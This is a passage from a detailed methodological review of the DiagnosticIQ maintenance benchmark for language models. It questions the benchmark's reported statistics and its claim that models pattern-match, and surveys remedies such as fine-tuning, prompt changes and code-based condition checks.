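A correlation of 0.896 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41, and models would have to get almost every rule entirely right or entirely wrong. But on average, only 18.8% of rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. De Silva and colleagues also state that rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as ordinary ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. Their appendix gives a factor of six, but that follows from the 0.896 correlation.

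Correlations reported elsewhere also make 0.896 look unlikely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups of students to a treatment, puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. A closer comparison is MGSM, a test that includes each school mathematics problem in ten languages. When Miller (2024) allowed for this repetition in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard errors became 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of 0.28. Questions from the same maintenance rule are unlikely to be much more alike than translations of the same problem.

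The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two versions of the statistic, one for how alike single measurements are and one for how reliable their average is. *An Internal Consistency Reliability Study*, which tested an app for recording therapy data, reports 0.804 for the first and 0.980 for the second on the same data. Calculating the effective sample size requires the first. For DiagnosticIQ, the second is the share of the variance between rule averages that isn't due to chance. That share is 0.045 out of 0.049, or about 0.9, which is close to the published value. De Silva and colleagues haven't confirmed this explanation.

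Even an effective sample size of 450 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that every rule has the same number of questions. Every model got at least 49% of its right answers from the fifth of the rules that contributed the most. If all rules had the same number of questions, a model as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 could get at most 26% of its right answers from a fifth of the rules, even if it answered all of their questions correctly. Some rules must therefore have far more questions than others, and allowing for this brings the effective sample size below 400.

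Macro accuracy, the headline measure, is even less precise. Fans, lighting, backup power supplies and plate-and-frame heat exchangers have one rule each, so these four rules determine a quarter of the score. If accuracy varies between rules by the same 0.222 for every type of equipment, the 95% interval for macro accuracy is about ±7 points. De Silva and colleagues publish ±2.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they commit in their appendix to rule-level intervals.

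Scores for single types of equipment are the least certain. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. Only air handling units, with 55 rules as clusters, meet that minimum.

### Can the top models be ranked?

Only one point separates the top three models on the basic version. Wide intervals for each model don't by themselves rule out a ranking, because the models answered the same questions. As Miller explains, comparing two models question by question removes the variation that comes from questions that are hard for both.

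De Silva and colleagues made this kind of comparison between the top two models. The p-value was 0.154 when they treated each question as independent and 0.507 when they used one average per rule. The rule-level test found no significant difference in any of the four closest pairs of top models. That test doesn't use the intraclass correlation, so these models can't be ranked whether the true correlation is 0.896 or 0.24.

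De Silva and colleagues nevertheless claim in the main text that Elo ratings break the tie. These ratings are based on how often one model is right when another is wrong. Opus leads Gemini by 1727 to 1698. The published 95% intervals overlap slightly, running from 1711 to 1742 for Opus and from 1684 to 1714 for Gemini, although De Silva and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping.

The Elo intervals are also too narrow because they treat related questions as independent. De Silva and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions and recalculating the ratings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole clusters of related questions. Drawing all the questions about a rule together would probably make the intervals about three times as wide, which is far too wide to establish a 29-point lead.

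The largest effects in the benchmark are too big to be due to the small number of rules. Opus's 23-point loss on selection questions, for example, is several times the uncertainty from having so few. The sample is large enough to show that this loss is real, but too small to show why it happens.

### Does uneven accuracy show that models recognize rule shapes?

De Silva and colleagues also take the differences in accuracy between rules as a sign that models recognize the overall shape of certain rules instead of working out what the conditions imply. They argue that a model that evaluated every question's conditions equally well would have similar accuracy on every rule, apart from chance, but models get nearly everything right on some rules and do badly on others.

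To measure the effect, they simulated a model with the same chance of answering every question correctly and counted the rules on which accuracy reached 90%. Real models had more such rules than the simulation. Opus had 3.2 times as many, o1 had 8.1 times as many, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 had 45 times as many, with a median of 10.2. They call this their most direct evidence for rule-shape recognition.

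The simulation is meant to control for some rules being harder than others, but it assumes that all rules are equally hard. It therefore rules out only that a model is equally competent on every rule. A human engineer who knows chillers well and cooling towers poorly would get nearly all the questions from some rules right and many from others wrong, even while reasoning carefully about every condition. Since the questions from one rule share their causes, one piece of knowledge can determine the answers to dozens of them.

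The larger ratios for weaker models are not stronger evidence. A simulated model with 48% accuracy almost never reaches 90% on a rule with dozens of questions, so the ratio becomes huge even if the real model scores that high on only a few rules.

The distribution is also less split than De Silva and colleagues suggest when they call it sharply bimodal, meaning that it has two separate peaks. On average, 31.2% of rules had an accuracy between 40% and 60%, compared with 18.8% at the two extremes combined. Their bimodality coefficient, for which values above 0.555 suggest two peaks, averages 0.439. They write that the top two models exceed this threshold, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro does, at 0.586, while Qwen3.6-35B is at 0.547. A distribution with a single peak near 100% and a long tail can also exceed the threshold.

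They also observe that strong and weak models have nearly identical curves for how their right answers are spread across rules. The uneven number of questions per rule explains much of this, since any model will get many of its right answers from the rules with the most questions.

The panel's results were also split, with 12 questions that nobody got right and 19 that most people got right. De Silva and colleagues attribute that split to missing specialist knowledge. Missing knowledge would explain the models' uneven accuracy as well as rule-shape recognition does, and we can't tell from the spread across rules which explanation is correct.

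### Prompts and output limits

The models answered zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt. Many of them listed several options, and an example would have shown them that each question expects exactly one. Scores also depended on the prompt's short description of the equipment. Removing it lowered macro accuracy by 8.8 points for Opus and 10.2 points for Mistral Small.

De Silva and colleagues limited each output to 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models can use thousands of tokens before they answer. If the limit includes this reasoning, a model may run out of tokens first, and its blank answer would count as wrong. Similar limits probably lowered some scores in Zhao and colleagues' tests of reversed mathematics problems.

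Some results are consistent with the limit having cut models short. GPT-5 scored 65.9% on the basic version, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the smaller and older Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these scores have many other possible explanations, and the results for o1 point the other way, because its wrong answers on the ten-option version tended to list several options, so few can have been blank. Nothing published shows that the limit affected any model. Data on the share of outputs that reached it would settle the question.

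The strangest result came from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI and the only model to score higher with ten options than with four. Pooled over all questions, it scored 26.3% with four options, where guessing would give 25%, and 29.1% with ten, where guessing would give 10%. With that ten-option score, it should have scored much higher with four options, about 55% under Luce's choice rule.

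De Silva and colleagues cite this model's low score as evidence that training data and instruction tuning matter as well as size. Those factors might explain a low score on both versions, but not a higher score on the harder version. A fault in the four-option run is more likely, such as answers that the marking program couldn't read or outputs that ended too early. Until someone checks the raw outputs, the four-option score is weak evidence of what the model knows about maintenance.

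## Do the failures show pattern-matching rather than reasoning?

De Silva and colleagues interpret several of their results as signs of pattern-matching. They think models recognize a familiar-looking maintenance rule and answer from that, without working out what its conditions imply. But the benchmark records only answers, not the processes inside a model that produce them. To test the claim, we have to work out how the answers would change with the question if the model were pattern-matching, and whether they would change differently if it were reasoning.

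### What each account predicts

| Change to the question | If the model evaluates the conditions | If the model matches patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions in other words | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes, because the question looks unfamiliar |
| Words shared by the question and one option masked | Little loss, unless a masked word carried needed information | A large loss, if shared words guided the choice |
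| Question hidden, options shown | Accuracy near guessing, unless the options give the question away | Accuracy well above guessing, if features of the options guided the choice |
| Comparisons reversed | The answer changes wherever the cause no longer fits | The original answer usually stays |

A pattern-matcher could pass some of the four tests. Suppose a model has learned that an idle chiller drawing power probably has an oil heater running. It could recognize that situation in symbols or in prose, whether or not the question and options share words, and still answer "oil heater" after the power reading is reversed. A model that picks whichever option repeats the most words from the question would also fail the masking test.

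A model that evaluates the conditions can still answer wrongly, because it may misread a comparison or not know that chillers have oil heaters. A wrong answer is therefore evidence of pattern-matching only if it is the kind of error that pattern-matching would produce.

### Do models pick the option that resembles the question?

De Silva and colleagues compare the models with a simple method that picks the option whose vector is closest to the question's. They write that this method beats 14 of the 29 models when there are ten options (by their own macro scores, it beats 16) and conclude that many models fall back on lexical similarity when the list grows. On the basic version, the method scores 52.7%, higher than five models, including Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, although De Silva and colleagues write that it trails every model there.

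The method benefits from how the team built the questions. For four-option selection questions, they used the same embedding model to find dissimilar rules and took the distractors from them. Causes from such rules tend to involve other machines and sensors, so their vectors probably also lie far from the question's vector, which makes the right answer stand out. With ten options, most distractors come from similar rules, so much of this advantage should disappear.

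The method should do badly on elimination questions, because the right answer is the option that fits the equipment's readings least. Its pooled score with ten options is 23.4%. If it got every elimination question wrong, it would have scored about 30% on selection questions, better than 16 of the 23 models with published selection scores.

But a method can outscore a model that doesn't use it. Many of the beaten models score zero on questions where they list several options, whereas the method always picks one. A better test would check whether a model's wrong answers tend to be the options closest to the question, but De Silva and colleagues don't report this. They do rank the three wrong options by how close they are in meaning to the right answer. On the basic version, the models' wrong answers had an average rank of 1.84, and picking at random among the wrong options would give 2. They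 note that strong and weak models have almost identical ranks and infer that all models make errors of the same semantic kind, but nearly random errors would also produce almost identical ranks.

In a more direct test, they masked words that appear in the conditions and in exactly one option, replacing each with a placeholder. About 60% of the questions contained such a word, and the rest served as a control. Masking lowered the four leading models' accuracy by 2.1 points on average, and no model lost more than 3.0. Accuracy on the control questions barely changed. If the models had relied on shared words, masking more of them should have lowered accuracy further, but the loss peaked at 4.0 points for two words and fell to 1.5 for three or more.

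The experiment is good evidence that repeated words account for little of the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and its closest competitors, but it has gaps. Some of the masked words must have been in wrong options, where masking could help a model and hide part of the harm it did elsewhere. Related words such as "airflow" and "fan" stayed unmasked, although an embedding would connect them. The test also covered only the strongest models, not those that the simple method beats.

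### Does the wording matter?

De Silva and colleagues also rewrote the symbolic conditions as prose, so that a cooling valve reading above 97% became a valve that is "nearly fully open". They report that macro accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models, and conclude that models rely on the symbolic layout when reasoning.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The individual changes in the table average 4.0 points, while comparing the prose scores with the main leaderboard gives 3.4. The two sources differ much more for some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4.1 points according to the table but gained 2.6 according to the leaderboard. Both show that Opus lost 2.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost nothing, so the newest models in the test were hardly affected.

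Some of the loss may also come from missing information. Mistral Large wrote most of the prose, imitating examples the team had written by hand. In one published example, an air handling unit's cooling valve is almost fully open while the air it supplies is more than 3 degrees from the setpoint, but the prose version leaves out the air temperature, which is arguably the main symptom. If Mistral Large dropped conditions in the same way, even a model that carefully evaluated everything it was given would lose accuracy.

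Another variant changes only features that shouldn't affect the answer. The team shuffled the conditions and the options, put the option letters in parentheses or replaced them with other letters, and swapped the final sentence for an equivalent one. They report that Opus was about 48% consistent and that no model exceeded 51.5%.

"Consistent" is a misleading word for this measure because Li and colleagues, who devised it, count a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the change. The score therefore can't be higher than the model's accuracy on the original questions. Opus got 58.7% of the ten-option questions right, so it would have scored only 58.7% even if the changes had never affected an answer. The last column of the table divides the share of questions answered correctly both times by the share answered correctly originally.

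| Model | Right originally | Right after the changes | Right both times | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 56.9% | 57.3% | 46.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 52.5% | 44.9% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Granite 4 Small | 20.0% | 15.2% | 8.0% | 40% |
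| Mistral Medium | 30.2% | 21.1% | 34.0% | impossible |
| Mistral Small | 28.4% | 20.4% | 36.3% | impossible |

The Mistral rows must contain an error, because a model can't be right both times more often than it is right once. The accuracy changes reported for these two models also seem wrong. They are gains of 4 and 8 points, but the leaderboard implies losses of 9 and 8. The scores for the other eight models in the published table, including two Gemma models not shown here, fit the definition and agree with the leaderboard to within about a point.

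Opus kept about four in five of its right answers and gained slightly more new ones than it lost. If its right answers before and after the changes had been unrelated, it would have answered only 35% of the questions correctly both times. It may have lost the other fifth because several of the ten options on those questions seemed about equally good, so a new order was enough to change its choice. Running the unchanged questions twice would show how many answers change even when the questions don't, but De Silva and colleagues don't report doing this.

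They also note that the 48% is close to the 46% that leading models scored in May 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the similarity means nothing because the two figures measure different things.

Rewording had little effect in general-knowledge tests too. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) compared 22 kinds of edit on four subjects from MMLU. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on average when a model reworded the questions, but by 43.8 when it reversed their logic. We'd expect this from models that follow the gist of a question however it is phrased but often miss a reversal. Some of the larger drop may come from the scoring, though, because a reversed question can have several right answers, and a model that finds only some of them gets 30% of the credit.

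### What makes a question hard?

If a model only recognized what a rule looks like, the number of calculations its conditions require shouldn't matter much. De Silva and colleagues examined this with their regression on Opus's answers and report that each additional comparison or mathematical operation cuts the odds of a right answer by 47%, while each additional AND, OR or NOT multiplies those odds by 2.3.

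These effects are probably per standard deviation, not per operation. The regression's intercept corresponds to an accuracy of 79%, close to Opus's actual 78%, as expected if the features were rescaled to average zero. Without rescaling, the intercept would correspond to the predicted accuracy on a question with no text and no options.

The two effects are also hard to separate, because an extra condition in a rule usually adds both a comparison and an AND. For a question one standard deviation above average on both counts, the effects nearly cancel, and the odds of a right answer are only about 25% higher than for an average question. The finding is that Opus does better on questions with more connectives when the number of comparisons is the same, not that it does much better or worse on complicated rules. The questions with more connectives may have more plain status conditions, such as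 "pump running".

The published standard errors treat questions from the same rule as independent. If they are tripled, in line with the recalculated design effect of about 11, both effects remain significant, but the small benefit of longer questions does not. However, none of the features predicts much. The regression's pseudo-R-squared is 0.04, where 0 means it predicts no better than giving every question the same chance of a right answer.

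With those reservations, the drop in accuracy from extra operations is slight evidence against pure pattern-matching. A model that ignored the comparisons should do no worse when a rule contains more of them, unless such rules are also less familiar. The drop looks more like the result of a model evaluating the conditions and sometimes getting them wrong.

De Silva and colleagues also showed models the whole rule, including its alternative sets of conditions, instead of only the set that had been met. Opus and two Mistral models gained between 0.9 and 1.6 points. The team sees this as further evidence that structure supports reasoning. But the whole rule also contains more information about what the engineers were looking for, which would help a model whether it was reasoning or matching patterns.

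Every model failed the same 144 of the 5,180 selection questions. Of these, 32 concern air conditioners for computer rooms. That is 11.4% of the questions about this equipment, compared with 2.8% of questions across all equipment. After looking at a sample, De Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to nested time conditions, long causal chains and distractors that resemble the right answer. They suggest that these air conditioners demand the most genuine multi-step reasoning.

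Their own statistics make that doubtful. The ten rules for this equipment contain 21 conditions in total, about two each, compared with nearly six per rule for air handling units. A rule with two conditions gives a model little to reason about and leaves many causes open, so the questions may be hard because they are underspecified. When 29 models all miss a question, the answer key should also be rechecked.

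### Do good explanations show reasoning?

Five experts rated Mistral Large's explanations from 0 to 10 on whether they cited the right principles and matched how a technician would think. The ratings were mostly favorable, with about 85% agreement at a threshold of 8. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models reason competently as long as a question follows the usual template.

The explanation for the idle chiller does read like reasoning, because each step follows from a condition in the question. The steps are that the machine isn't cooling anything, that the power must therefore be going to an auxiliary component rather than the compressor, and that this component is an oil heater, which keeps the lubricant at the right thickness while the chiller is idle.

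An expert rated the explanation for the pump question 2 out of 10, though it reads just as smoothly. Mistral Large took the motor drive's constant output as a sign of "stable and expected load conditions," when it is the fault the rule is meant to detect, and attributed the problem to the pressure sensors. The model used the condition but interpreted it backwards, and its answer still matched the key.

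All 27 explanations were for unaltered questions, where reasoning and recall lead to the same answer. In both published examples, the explanation comes after the answer, so it may justify a choice already made. Explanations of inverted questions would be much more informative. If a model still described the chiller's power draw as high, it would have overlooked the reversal. If it described the draw as low but still gave reasons for choosing an oil heater, experts could judge those reasons. In the drug-safety test discussed earlier, most explanations mentioned the changed detail even though the answers often stayed the same, so overlooking the change is unlikely to explain all the failures.

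### Can models answer without the question?

In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues found that language models could beat simple baselines on multiple-choice tests when they saw only the answer options. This suggested that high scores might come from cues in the options. But a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone. They used pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different right answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options can't get more than half of these right on average. Twelve models, all now long out of date, ranked in nearly the same order on 820 such questions as on the original tests. No model therefore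 seemed to owe its rank to cues in the options, although the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on them equally.

Newer models can also answer some questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models three tests with and without the question text. Without it, GPT-5 got 55.7% of grade-school science questions right. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

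The team then read 180 written reasoning traces to see how the models chose their answers. Some of the methods were as shallow as critics had feared. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

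Other traces recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then picked the right option, but only 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. Reconstructing a missing question and answering it is a skill, so high accuracy without the question doesn't by itself show shallow pattern-matching. But a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on this and treat the traces as soft evidence.

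Medical questions should be harder to reconstruct, since many include a long patient history. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) still found that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b typically got 40 to 50% right when shown only the four answer options. The researchers attribute this to superficial cues such as style and shared words, but they didn't analyze the models' reasoning, so informed guessing may have contributed.

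They also presented each question in several formats, for example with Roman numerals or without labels, and measured the share of questions a model got right in every format. With the questions hidden, that share fell to between 0.6% and 9.8%, which they see as proof that the models were relying on fragile shortcuts. But one format replaces the right option with "None of the provided options", and a model that can't see the question has almost no way to notice, so a steep drop was close to inevitable.

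The same format, in which the right option is missing, also limits the results when models can see the questions. GPT-5 mini averaged 84% across seven formats but was right in all seven on only 58% of the questions. It scored about 64% with the right option missing, so it could not have been right in all seven on more than about 64%. When models changed just one of their seven answers, the cause was usually a format that changed the task by asking them to reject all the options, select every wrong option, or answer without a list. Changes in a question's appearance affected strong models much less than changes in what it asked them to do.

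De Silva and colleagues report no test with the conditions hidden, although it would be easy to run. Opus would see the equipment and the four options but not the sensor readings. Even without the readings, it could rule out an overwritten lighting schedule in a question about a pump. If it scored nearly as well as usual, most of its 77.8% on the basic version would come from knowing which causes go with which machine, which would help explain why it kept the same answers after the readings were reversed. If its score fell sharply, the conditions would clearly matter, and the inversion result would be harder to explain.

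### Does the length of an option matter?

A model can also favor an option because it is longer than the others. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pad the options of MMLU questions without adding hints, so that "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The smallest Qwen 2.5 model scored 60% on the original questions, 89% when only the right option was longer and 36% when only a wrong one was. GPT-4o's score changed much less, from 85% to 90% with a longer right option and to 83% with a longer wrong one.

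The team checked 100 of the padded questions by hand and found a problem with only one. But a model with access to the answer may make the right option sound more convincing in ways people don't notice. Wu and Liu found that padding all the options raised accuracy by about 9 points, whether or not the added text was relevant. Since every option grew, length alone can't easily explain the gain.

*Stress Testing Generalization* covered only models that answer without reasoning first, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. DiagnosticIQ also has some protection against cues such as option length. All its options come from one pool of 193 causes and actions, so the same phrase is the right answer to some questions and a distractor in others. Simply picking long options would therefore help a model on some questions and hurt it on others.

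### One word for several faults

The evidence suggests that "pattern-matching" covers several faults that don't always occur together. A model might favor an option because it repeats words from the question, is long, suits the type of equipment, or fits a rule the model remembers but never checks against the readings. Opus did well when the words shared by the question and the option were removed, but mostly kept its answer when the comparisons were reversed. Sonnet 4.6 did no worse when prose replaced symbols, but kept only 76% of its right answers when the order and labels of the options changed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, did slightly better with prose.

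A model that lists three causes when the test accepts only one, or that avoids "None of the above", may have interpreted the conditions correctly, so these errors don't necessarily show poor reasoning.

Recall and reasoning are also hard to separate. An engineer who sees an idle chiller drawing power remembers possible causes, such as oil heaters, and then checks which one fits the readings. The traces that Balepur and colleagues read likewise contain recalled facts, elimination and inference. A model can also do the reasoning and then abandon it, as one did in a reversed mathematics problem. So it makes more sense to ask how much an answer depends on the conditions in the question than to ask whether a model reasons at all.

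Looking inside a model could help answer this question. In activation patching, researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and see whether the output changes. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses this technique to trace how models do multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps, and finds that they use shortcuts. The result may not hold for multiple-choice questions about equipment.

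The technique would suit inverted questions, though. Researchers could run a model on "above 5 kW" and "below 5 kW", copy the internal state at the comparison from one run into the other, and measure how the model's score for the oil heater changes. If the score never changed, wherever in the model they copied the state, the direction of the comparison would probably not be affecting the answer. If it changed but the oil heater still came first, the model would be taking the reversal into account and still ranking the heater as the best option.

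The evidence so far makes it unlikely that the leading models answer maintenance questions mainly from shared words or familiar phrasing. Masking and prose each lowered their scores by only a few points, and they kept most of their right answers after shuffling and relabeling. The case for pattern-matching is stronger for small models, which lost more accuracy when the wording or the length of the options changed. Granite 4 Small kept only 40% of its right answers after the surface changes, but its initial score was only 20%, so it may have guessed many of them.

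Even the leading models plausibly pay too little attention to the direction of comparisons, but this has not been established. The main evidence is that inverting the conditions hardly changed how three models ranked the listed causes, and the doubts about the answer key and the missing control still apply. Uneven accuracy across rules adds little evidence, since gaps in knowledge would also produce it. None of these tests has shown the broader claim that models treat rules as templates instead of evaluating their conditions.

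## What makes models less prone to these failures?

De Silva and colleagues tried several ways to raise accuracy on maintenance questions but reported no results for them on DiagnosticIQ Pro or DiagnosticIQ Aug. Most evidence on whether remedies help when options are added or conditions are changed comes from other fields, and much of it is discouraging.

### Fine-tuning on one kind of equipment

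De Silva and colleagues trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on questions about air handling units and tested them on the other equipment. They used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example outputs, here explanations with answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

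| Model | Training | Air handling units | Other equipment | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 50.9% | 44.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Supervised | 52.3% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | GRPO | 53.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Granite 3.3 | None | 59.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Granite 3.3 | Supervised | 58.8% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| Granite 3.3 | GRPO | 54.9% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 | None | 56.5% | 66.9% | 61.6% |
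| Qwen3 | Supervised | 68.9% | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 | GRPO | 55.3% | 64.8% | 64.5% |

The largest gains in macro accuracy were 12.8 points for Llama with GRPO and 10.5 for Qwen3 with supervised training. De Silva and colleagues conclude that supervised training suits models that already reason before answering, and GRPO suits the rest. But Qwen3 was the only reasoning model of the three, so the difference may be specific to that model.

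It's unclear what the models learned. With GRPO, Llama gained 17 points on the other equipment but only 2 on air handling units, and Granite lost 4 points on air handling units. If the models had learned about air handling units, they should have improved most on those, and if they had learned to format answers properly, they should have improved on both kinds of equipment. The other equipment also wasn't entirely new to the models, because the rules for air handling units use 172 of the 193 causes in the benchmark.

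The untrained models also scored higher in this experiment than on the main leaderboard, by 15 points for Qwen3 and 10 for Llama. The experiment used a different answer format for each model, with room for reasoning. Changing the format may therefore raise scores about as much as the training does.

Listing several options probably lowered many models' scores on DiagnosticIQ Pro. GRPO should discourage this because it rewards only answers that match the key. It could make inversion errors worse, though. If training always rewards the same cause for the same readings, a model may learn to link them without using the direction of the comparison. Running the trained models on the two harder versions would test both predictions.

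Khan and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects accuracy on longer lists of options, using the small encoder Laya. They trained it mainly on sorting messages, including a question that assigns support tickets to 12 topics. Before training, Laya's accuracy on that question with 12 options was 77% of its accuracy with two. After training, the ratio was 94%.

Little of this carried over to a question about which human resources topic a request concerned. The drop in Laya's accuracy from two options to twelve shrank only from 13.8 points to 11.2, and its twelve-option accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Adding 443 examples of the new question raised accuracy by another 6.6 points. Laya gives every option a probability and picks the highest, so it can't lose points by listing several answers. Its results suggest that training teaches a model to tell particular options apart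 more than to handle long lists in general.

### Changing the prompt

Models lose roughly 9 to 10 points without the equipment description. Much of the loss may come from the missing equipment name, which is also in the description field. Without the name, the question about the idle chiller contains only a run status and a power reading, which don't identify the machine. The descriptions themselves are only a sentence or two, such as a definition of a pump, so it would be surprising if a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 lost that many points just from lacking them. Every model on the leaderboard already had the description, so adding it can't reduce the losses reported there.

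A worked example might help more. De Silva and colleagues gave Mistral Large new rules from experts, each with about ten candidate actions. The model ranked the right action first 41.7% of the time without an example, 58.3% with one and 50.0% with two to five. The paper reports 11 rules, but these percentages fit 12 questions, with five, seven and six right answers, so one example added only two right answers. Although the lists were long, the team didn't test whether an example reduces the accuracy lost by lengthening them.

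Gliozzo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows*, tested a more elaborate prompt on FailureSensorIQ, the benchmark about sensors and failures. Their software passes the question, options, equipment name and other details to the model as labeled fields and requires the answer in a fixed format. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 60.2% for Qwen3-8B, by 8 to 9 percentage points for Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 405B.

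The new prompt also included a statement that exactly one option was true. That statement alone might account for much of the gain by preventing the models from selecting too many options. Gliozzo and colleagues didn't test it separately.

They tested changes in appearance. Changing the option letters shifted accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and combining this with rewording shifted it by about 2.3 points, whereas the original study reported drops of 5 to 20%. They didn't lengthen the lists to ten options or reverse any conditions.

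### Reasoning before answering

In the medical tests by Guo and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the loss from added distractors, but it made models somewhat more likely to choose "None of the above" when the right answer was missing. With three distractors, the average gain was 8.5 points on the Indian entrance exams, 4.0 on the United States licensing exam and 2.4 on real cases. When the right answer was included, accuracy barely changed on the two exams and fell by 2.0 points on the real cases.

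The chat version of GPT-5.2 lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy on the three sets when told to write out its reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues suggest that models may overthink questions that mainly require recall. But writing out steps when told to isn't the same as the extended thinking that developers train reasoning models to do.

Extended thinking has widely varying effects on how models handle changed conditions. It nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's difficulty with facts that override a default rule, but made almost no difference on modified children's puzzles. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) also found mixed effects in fact-checking. It gave models claims with evidence, and changed a number in true claims so that the evidence contradicted them and the correct verdict became false.

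With thinking, Qwen3-32B correctly rejected 78% of the claims in which a wrong number was written out in words, up from 59% without it. The change most like an inversion was making a percentage negative. Qwen3-32B rejected 34% of those claims with thinking and 43% without, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 59% with thinking and 55% without. There were only 51 such claims, so these differences amount to a few answers. GPT-5, which always used thinking in this test, rejected a third of them. Some models may have taken the minus sign for a dash or a typo.

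De Silva and colleagues didn't test any model on inverted maintenance questions both with and without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, seldom gave the keyed answer to these questions, but the key is so debatable that this doesn't show whether reasoning made its answers more sensible.

### Averaging over orders and shortlisting

One remedy for a model's bias toward certain option positions is to ask the same question with the options in several random orders and average the probabilities. Khan and colleagues tried this on Laya and its fine-tuned version. With ten orders of twelve options, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points, and with five orders of 24 options it changed by −0.4 and +1.3. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, and ten orders required ten times as much computation.

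Averaging answers across different option orders might help more with models that strongly favor certain positions, such as the two Korean models that chose most of their answers from the start of a hundred-option list. It is unlikely to help with inverted conditions, because a model that misses the word "below" can miss it however the options are ordered.

Khan and colleagues also tested shortlisting, in which the model answers the full question and then chooses again among its top few options. The best shortlist length improved accuracy by 0 to 2.6 points, and again the gains were not clearly different from zero. They picked that length using the test questions, so even these gains are probably overestimates.

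Shortlisting two options raised the original model's accuracy on the support-ticket question from 74.1% to 76.7%. The right answer was on at least 90% of the shortlists, so the model chose it at most 85% of the time when it was available. Asking the model again about the same two options gives it no new information about them. Laya answered 96 to 99% of two-option questions correctly when the wrong option was random, but the wrong option on a shortlist is usually the most tempting one.

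### Leaving comparisons to ordinary code

A program can compare a reading of 2 kW with a limit of 5 kW without making a mistake, so the model doesn't have to interpret the direction of a comparison symbol. Code reads the sensors, works out which conditions hold and passes the result to the model, for example that the chiller is stopped and its power draw is below the limit for the oil-heater rule. De Silva and colleagues suggest adding tools for numerical evaluation, but they didn't test any.

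Such a tool would have little to calculate in DiagnosticIQ, because the questions give conditions that already hold instead of sensor readings. For example, a question states that power input is above 5 kW, and the model must work out what could cause it. Code could still help by checking the stated conditions against the stored rule. For the inverted chiller question, it would find that the oil-heater rule doesn't apply, and the system could then withhold that rule's causes or warn the model.

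Checking a rule's conditions in code would reliably prevent a model from applying the rule when they aren't met. But it wouldn't establish that the cause is absent, as the stopped chiller drawing 2 kW shows. Code also can't rank ten plausible causes if the rules don't, or detect that an engineer set a threshold too high.

Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested how well a similar division of labor works in logic. A language model translates the premises and a proposed conclusion into formal logic, and a separate program, Prover9, checks whether the conclusion follows. The researchers ran five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 81 problems, then replaced key nouns in the problems with implausible ones.

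When the models answered directly, the new nouns lowered their accuracy by 11 to 41 points. When they translated the problems for the solver Prover9 instead, accuracy changed by less than 5 points for every model. But the translations were often poor, so this method was right on only 60 to 70% of the original problems, compared with 88 to 93% for the same models reasoning step by step. Even on the altered problems, step-by-step reasoning scored 5 to 23 points higher.

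Adding worked reasoning to the translation examples raised accuracy by 1 to 10 points on a larger set of 204 problems, but accuracy remained lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for all five models. Translation should be less of an obstacle in maintenance, where engineers have already written the rules in a form a program can run.

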